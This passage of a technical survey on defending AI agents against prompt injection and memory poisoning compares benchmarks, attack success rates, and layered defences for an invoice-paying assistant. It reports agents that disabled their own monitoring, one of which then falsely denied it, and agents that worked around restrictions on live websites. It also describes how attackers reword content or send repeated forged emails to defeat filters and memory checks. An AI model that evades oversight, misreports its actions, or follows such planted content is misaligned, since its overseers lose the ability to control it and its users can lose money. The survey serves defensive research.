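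Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request leaves more open. They sorted requests into three groups: those that name the action and every detail, those that name the action but leave a detail such as the payee to a document, and those that tell the agent to do whatever a document asks. Adapted attacks against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% on the most open ones. When the agent is supposed to take its tasks from a document, an attack can look like another ordinary task, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands has little to detect.

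"Pay the supplier's invoice" belongs in the middle group because the account number comes from the mail. The bookkeeper could avoid this by including the account number in the request.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE (which accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user) didn't show this pattern. Their rates stayed at or below 11% for all three kinds of request. On many of the most open requests, Progent and DRIFT permitted only read-only tools, so the attacker had nothing useful to trigger, but the agent could also do little for a user who wanted the to-do list done.

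### Does the wording matter to a fixed rule?

Much of the reputation of Progent, FIDES and CaMeL rests on tests against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Filters also did well on this kind of test until someone adapted the attacks. That is a reason to distrust near-zero attack success rates for any defence that hasn't been tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

Rewording an attack does not get it past an information-flow rule, because the rule does not depend on the attacker's wording. The strict rule in FIDES, for example, blocks any payment that uses an untrusted value, whatever the text contains. Ma and colleagues make this argument for CaMeL and ROPE, on the condition that somebody has specified the policies correctly.

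A competent attacker would target that condition. The attacker might find a source that the deployer has wrongly labelled as trusted, or a policy that checks the decision to pay but not which account is paid. The code may also lose a label as data passes through it, as in the faulty mail-search tool that Jiang and colleagues found. Where the rule refers a case to a person, wording matters again, because a plausible email can persuade a bookkeeper to approve it.

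The reply is weaker for defences that rely on a model's judgement, because rewording can affect that judgement. Progent uses a language model to draft policies, DRIFT uses one to check departures from the plan, and ATrust uses one to decide what is relevant. In tests by Ma and colleagues, adapted attacks more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on each of the three main models, although it never rose above 9.0%.

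The argument about wording seems right, but adaptive testing is still needed. A test of CaMeL or FIDES should concentrate on labels, policies and approvals, which six rounds of rewriting an email barely test.

### Attacks on a complete local agent

AgentDojo and its successors run a model in a simplified loop written for the test. For *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead ran OpenClaw and two related agents much as a user would, each in an isolated container. They planted fake credentials with unique markers, then searched for them in nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs.

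Their benchmark has 406 tasks. In 100 of them the attacker supplies a malicious skill or plugin, and in 60 the attack tampers with memory or settings. Another 146 test whether credentials leak while the agent works, and the last 100 use prompt injection. The benchmark exists in two versions. An abstract for the ICML conference calls it *SafeClawBench*, counts 436 tasks and gives slightly different headline rates. The version with 406 tasks uses the name SafeClawArena, and its overall attack success rates are these:

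| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

NemoClaw mainly runs the tools under a separate user account, which made little difference. SeClaw adds a sandbox, audits of skills and memory, and checks on inputs and outputs. It helped the two GPT models greatly but the others hardly at all.

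The nearly constant total for Claude Opus 4.6 is misleading because the success rates of different attacks moved in opposite directions. Moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the success rate of malicious skills and plugins from 54.0% to 18.0%, but raised that of tampering with memory and settings from 10.0% to 31.7% and that of credential leaks from 8.2% to 17.1%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate of prompt injection rose from 58.0% to 71.0%. Niu and colleagues attribute such increases partly to SeClaw's structured tools. To send a notification in SeClaw, a model must fill in a form with required fields, and some models enter the real password. On OpenClaw, a model could write the notification in its own words and leave the password out.

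Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model, because a plugin runs as ordinary code inside the runtime and the model can't refuse to run it. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins that come with skills. This is a sound way to stop the attack, but users lose the feature. SeClaw's memory audit and snapshots lowered the success rate of the memory attacks they were meant to stop by only about one percentage point.

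These tests used software versions from March 2026, and both the agents and the models have changed since. A newer test from October, *AutoRedClaw* (2026), is hardly more reassuring. It targets the files where such agents keep memories, user details and standing instructions. Its attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on average on OpenClaw and on Nanobot, a similar agent, and 65% of the time on OpenAI's Codex. An automated search produced the attacks, so these rates apply to refined attacks, not typical ones.

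The rates are also far above the 2% to 3% that Gray Swan measured for recent Claude models in browser tests. Those tests covered hostile web content, while these attacks come through skills, settings and memory, so a firm can't infer how secure its assistant is from the injection rate of the underlying model.

### From one attempt to twenty

ATrust's attack success rate of 4.37% on AgentDyn is one of the better results for a defence that still completes most tasks. Like the 3% in the earlier invoice example, it is a rate per attempt, so the risk grows with every email. Over 20 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

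$$1 - (1 - 0.0437)^{20} \approx 0.59.$$

To keep the risk over 20 attempts below 5%, a defence would need a rate of about 0.26% per attempt.

Real attempts are rarely independent. At one extreme, an attack might always work on 4.37% of tasks and never on the others, so sending it 20 times for the same task would leave the chance of success at 4.37%. AgentDyn's results suggest that tasks differ a lot, since the fixed attack on an undefended GPT-4o succeeded 18.9% of the time in the GitHub tasks and 69.5% in the daily-life ones. Even if attempts aren't independent, an attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 firms with the same 4.37% risk would succeed about 44 times on average.

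An attacker can also learn from failures, which may push the risk above 59%. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested this with 21 scenarios in which an attacking model read the defender's earlier answers and changed its approach, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was 0% to 1%, so a single-turn test would have made every defender look nearly perfect.

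Rates are comparable only if they count the same number of attempts. Gray Swan's 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 covers 15 attempts, which would be about 0.13% per attempt if they were independent. Comparing the 2.0% directly with ATrust's 4.37% makes the two look much closer than they are, even before allowing for the different tasks. Deployers can also limit the number of attempts, for example by blocking a sender after noticing a third strange email.

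### Rule-breaking without an attacker

Agents have also worked around restrictions when nobody was attacking them. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) discloses that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A filter for planted instructions doesn't help in these cases because there are none to find, but a sandbox or permission rule still applies as long as the agent can't switch it off.

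## Gaps in coverage and the effect of combining defences

Every defence misses some attacks, so deployers usually run several. Combining them helps more when each stops attacks that the others miss. The benefit also depends on which defences are available, and researchers have published far more against some attacks than against others.

### Where published defences cluster

Shahriar and colleagues read 123 papers on defence and found that 92 of them propose or evaluate at least one technique. They labelled each of the 92 with every type of technique it covers, for a total of 212 labels. The most common type was model-based monitoring, in which a second language model judges inputs or proposed actions, with 49 papers (53.3%). Limits on what the agent is allowed to do appear in 30 papers, and input filtering in 29.

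They also assigned each paper one point at which its main defence acts. In 72 papers (78.3%), it acts before the model reasons, for example by filtering a web page. In the other 20, it acts later, for example by checking a tool call. At least 29 of the 49 monitoring papers (53.3% of all 92) must therefore have a main defence that acts before the model reasons, so 53.3% is not the share of defences that check what an agent is about to do.

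Some attacks also receive more attention than others. Of the 81 papers with a main attack category, 30 address injection and 15 address poisoning or data extraction. Only three address compromised plugins and similar attacks that begin before the agent runs, and one addresses malicious prompts that spread between agents.

These numbers measure researchers' interest rather than protection, because thirty filters may all fail against the same reworded attack, while one access rule may block a whole route of attack. Only 18 of the 92 papers report security, utility, delay and cost together, so most of them don't give a deployer enough information to weigh the protection against its effects on utility, speed and expense.

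### Twelve systems and no protected memory

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten properties that a production agent platform should have. It rates twelve defence systems, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, on whether they address each property fully, partly or not at all.

| Property | Systems that address it at least partly |
|---|---|
| Checks on tool use | 11 |
| Isolation of untrusted input | 6 |
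| Records that support an audit | 4 |
| Containment of running tools | 2 |
| Recovery after an attack | 2 |
| Provenance of tools and other components | 1 |
| Integrity of memory | 0 |

Three of the eleven systems that check tool use do so only partly. One analyst made all the judgements, and a mark in the matrix means that a system addresses a property, not that it does so well.

The zero for memory in the matrix depends on which systems were included. A-MemGuard appeared in 2025, and Chen, Wang and colleagues themselves discuss a framework that authenticates writes to memory, but the matrix includes neither. The zero is good evidence that the main general-purpose defences did not cover memory, but it doesn't show that nobody had built a memory defence.

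Later work has narrowed the gap. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (June 2026) describes TMA-NM, which ties a memory's authority to its origin when the runtime writes it. This guards against laundering, in which a false record comes to look trustworthy. For example, the agent may summarise a forged email in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat the email's account number, or several planted records may confirm one another. In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences and never against TMA-NM, which blocked no legitimate work.

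Other papers from the summer of 2026 suggest the problem is far from solved. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that existing defences can often stop records that are harmful on their own, but do worse with records that cause harm only when the agent retrieves them together or a particular trigger appears. In July, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) still described dedicated work on such defences as limited.

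### Coverage of attacks on tool servers

Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 49 attacks on MCP systems with 13 defence tools, many of them commercial products. Eleven of the 13 cover tool poisoning, but only one covers memory poisoning, one covers traffic interception, and none covers poisoned messages between agents.

Here, a tool "covers" an attack if its design puts it in a position to detect, block or limit it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues did not test this by running attacks. Their percentages for each layer also need care, because they write that only MCP-Gateway covers any network-layer attacks, but their table lists two other tools at 25% each.

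Chu found no defence in seven of the 28 cells in the grid of layers and time scales, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. Some of the other cells offer little protection. For attacks that build up against tools across sessions, the only class of defence listed is human review, which becomes less reliable as the number of cases grows.

All these reviews find plenty of work on injected text and tool calls, but they differ on memory. The matrix of twelve systems and the comparison of MCP tools show little or no protection for memory, whereas Chu, whose survey includes A-MemGuard, lists three classes of memory defence. The reviews also cover some of the same systems (MCP-Guard appears in three of them), so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had examined different systems.

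### The arithmetic of two defences

Suppose two defences each miss 10% of attacks, and either one can stop an attack alone. If their failures are independent, both miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. If the same attacks defeat both, they jointly miss 10%, and the second defence adds nothing. For miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the general formula is

$$P_{\text{both}} = p_1 p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

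where $\varphi$ is the correlation between the failures. With two 10% miss rates this becomes $0.01 + 0.09\varphi$, so a moderate correlation of 0.43 gives a joint miss rate of about 4.9%.

For *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) collected 1,119 agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked, and showed them to four language-model judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules. One of the analyses calculated the median correlation between pairs of judges.

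| Pair | Misses alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

To make such results easier to compare, Yang works out how many independent defences would produce the measured joint miss rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{both}}}{\ln g}.$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, $n = \ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$, so the second judge counted as about a third of an independent defence.

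The table counts an action as caught if a judge refers it to a person. If nobody reviews it, the referral is a miss. On that stricter count, pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent defences, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions, and adding the rules reduced the misses to two.

Choosing judges from different vendors may not help much. In Yang's tests, pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were equivalent to at most 1.43 independent defences. One reason is that some actions are hard for every model to judge, but Yang could not determine how much of the correlation between judges this explains.

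How much a defence adds to a combination also depends on how much it misses on its own. On an unfamiliar collection of cloud and software-supply cases, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions. Even if those misses were fully independent of a judge's, the rules would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge missed. A better score for one layer is also not evidence that the combination is better. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

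Yang's results also don't establish that the two defences fail independently, because too few attacks got past both and no attacker adapted to the defences. An attacker who knows both defences will look for an action that passes both.

### Which pairs fail together

Two defences tend to fail together if they rely on the same kind of judgement, the same evidence or the same person. The pairs below show this for measures from earlier sections.

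| Pair | What can defeat both | What only one of them catches |
|---|---|---|
| An injection filter and a model trained to rank instructions | False data that contains no instruction | An instruction the filter removes but the model would have followed |
| Labels on tool results and provenance in memory | A source that somebody wrongly marked as trusted | False records written directly to memory, if provenance covers them |
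| A registry scan and a supplier's signature | Harmful code in a genuine release that the scanner misses | Tampering after the supplier signed the tool |
| A payment rule in the runtime and a payee list at the payment service | A person who approves the forged account in both | A payment sent after an attacker switches off the runtime's rule |

Miss rates can be multiplied only for defences against the same attack. A privacy layer and a payment rule might each miss 10% of the attacks they address, but those attacks are different, so multiplying the two rates doesn't give a combined miss rate.

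*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that pairs of defences did better when the two worked in different ways. It tested 13 defences on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in 52 combinations. Fixed attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time on average against pairs that only filtered or modified text, and 1.7% against pairs that also controlled tools or actions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference for leaked secrets. Several defences that relied on the model still leaked when combined, though less severely than alone. A fixed filter on the model's output stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks.

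### When defences interfere with each other

Adding defences can also make an agent useless. Chen, Li and colleagues compared a simple pair of defences with a stack of four, using the benchmark's fixed attacks and attacks tailored to the whole combination.

| Defences | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 14.0–18.0% |
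| Boundary marks around tool results, and a limited set of tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, Task Shield and CommandSans | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

With the four defences combined, the agent completed two of 40 ordinary tasks, and tailored attacks succeeded as often as they did against the pair of defences. The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences and six to a single defence.

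Some of the faults were trivial. In one task, Spotlighting's marker changed the file number "3" into a string that the file tool couldn't find. Exempting file numbers from marking solved this. In another task, the marker made the short title "Help me" long enough for CommandSans to inspect, and CommandSans deleted "Help" as a suspected instruction. Running CommandSans before Spotlighting solved that problem.

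A different repair, which preserved information about where cleaned text had come from, raised the four-part stack's completion rate from 5.0% to 35.0% without letting any fixed attack through, but this was still less than half the pair's rate. The researchers also turned their repairs into general rules for OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. When Codex used these rules to repair six new stacks, agents completed 87.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 71.9% when Codex had only the source code.

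### A recipe for poisoned memory

Chu proposes combinations of defences for seven kinds of attack, assuming an attacker who knows about them. The recipe for memory poisoning across sessions has four controls, all of which must be present. In the invoice firm they would work as follows:

- Access control limits who can write to the supplier notes.
- Provenance records that the new account number came from an email.
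- Retrieval ranks notes by how far their sources can be trusted, so a confirmed number comes before an emailed one.
- A-MemGuard compares the retrieved notes and discards one that disagrees with the rest.

Chu names two remaining risks. Several sources may agree on a malicious entry, or the agent's behaviour may drift slowly without any distinct attack. An attacker could create the first risk here by sending three emails with the same false account number. If the assistant saves all three, the false number is in the majority. Forged records have already defeated A-MemGuard this way.

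The four controls also share weaknesses. Access control doesn't stop the forged note, because the assistant is allowed to write notes. Provenance and ranking both depend on the source label, so if the runtime labels pasted text as the bookkeeper's own, both fail and the comparison is the only defence left.

Chu derived the recipe from the literature and didn't test the combination. It also needs parts that few systems have, including trust labels on tool results and audits of memory across sessions. For bank details, the earlier rule that allows payment only to confirmed accounts is simpler and probably safer.

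### A set of defences for the invoice firm

Chen, Wang and colleagues recommend five layers of control: keeping the plan separate from outside text, checking actions against a policy, containing tools while they run, protecting memory and records, and governing the supply of tools. They found no deployed system with all five. The measures below include at least one for each layer, though a small firm would need its software supplier's help with some of them.

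| Measure | Class | Boundary it guards | Who is responsible | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan fixed before the assistant reads the invoice | Local | Mail server to runtime | The firm's software supplier | False values in the invoice; steps the plan didn't foresee |
| A supplier record that only the bookkeeper can change | Local | Runtime to memory, and memory to later tasks | The firm | A forged account the bookkeeper confirms |
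| A rule that allows payment only to accounts in that record | Local | Runtime to payment server | The firm | Takeover of the runtime |
| A sandbox for opening attachments | Local | Attachment to the firm's computer | The firm | Harm inside the permitted folder |
| Placeholders for private values, with amounts compared on the device while the cloud model plans | Collaborative, device and cloud | Runtime to model provider | The firm | Values the detector misses; facts the provider can infer |
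| Training to rank instructions | Server-side | Model provider to runtime | The model provider | False data; attacks adapted to the model |
| A token that can pay only existing payees, up to a limit | Server-side | Runtime to payment server | The payment service | Wrong payments to existing payees; a dishonest service |
| A signed payment tool, with its version pinned | Server-side signature, local pinning | Registry to runtime | The tool supplier signs; the firm pins | A compromised supplier; changes on a remote server |

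If the forged invoice arrives, the plan still includes one payment, but the account number isn't in the supplier record, so the rule holds the payment. If an attacker has switched off the rule, the payment service refuses the unknown payee. The false note from June doesn't affect the rule, which never uses the assistant's notes.

These two checks depend on different software but on the same bookkeeper. Suppose each check fails on 2% of forged invoices through faults of its own, and the bookkeeper wrongly approves the account in 1% of cases, which defeats both. If the technical faults are independent, the overall failure rate is

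$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02^2 \approx 1.04\%.$$

A third technical check as good as the other two would lower this only to about 1.00%, while halving the bookkeeper's error rate would lower it to 0.54%. The firm would gain more from having a second person confirm new accounts, or from making sure the bookkeeper phones the supplier on a number from an old contract, because the number on the forged invoice may belong to the attacker.

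The order of the measures also matters. The privacy layer replaces the account number with `ACCOUNT_1`, so the payment rule has to run after the layer restores the real number. Otherwise the rule will compare the placeholder with the supplier record and block every payment. The firm should test the measures together on genuine invoices, including one from a supplier that has changed banks.

If the firm later divides the work among several agents, it will also need to protect the messages between them. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested signed messages, cleaning text passed between agents, narrow permissions and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Together these defences cut successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2% and added 225 milliseconds to a job with six agents and 15 messages. A signature would prove that the mail-reading agent sent the account number to the payment agent, but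 not that the number belongs to the supplier.

None of these measures recovers money already sent. The firm still has to compare its payments with its bank statements, keep a log that links each payment to its source, and know whom to call at the bank to try to stop a transfer.
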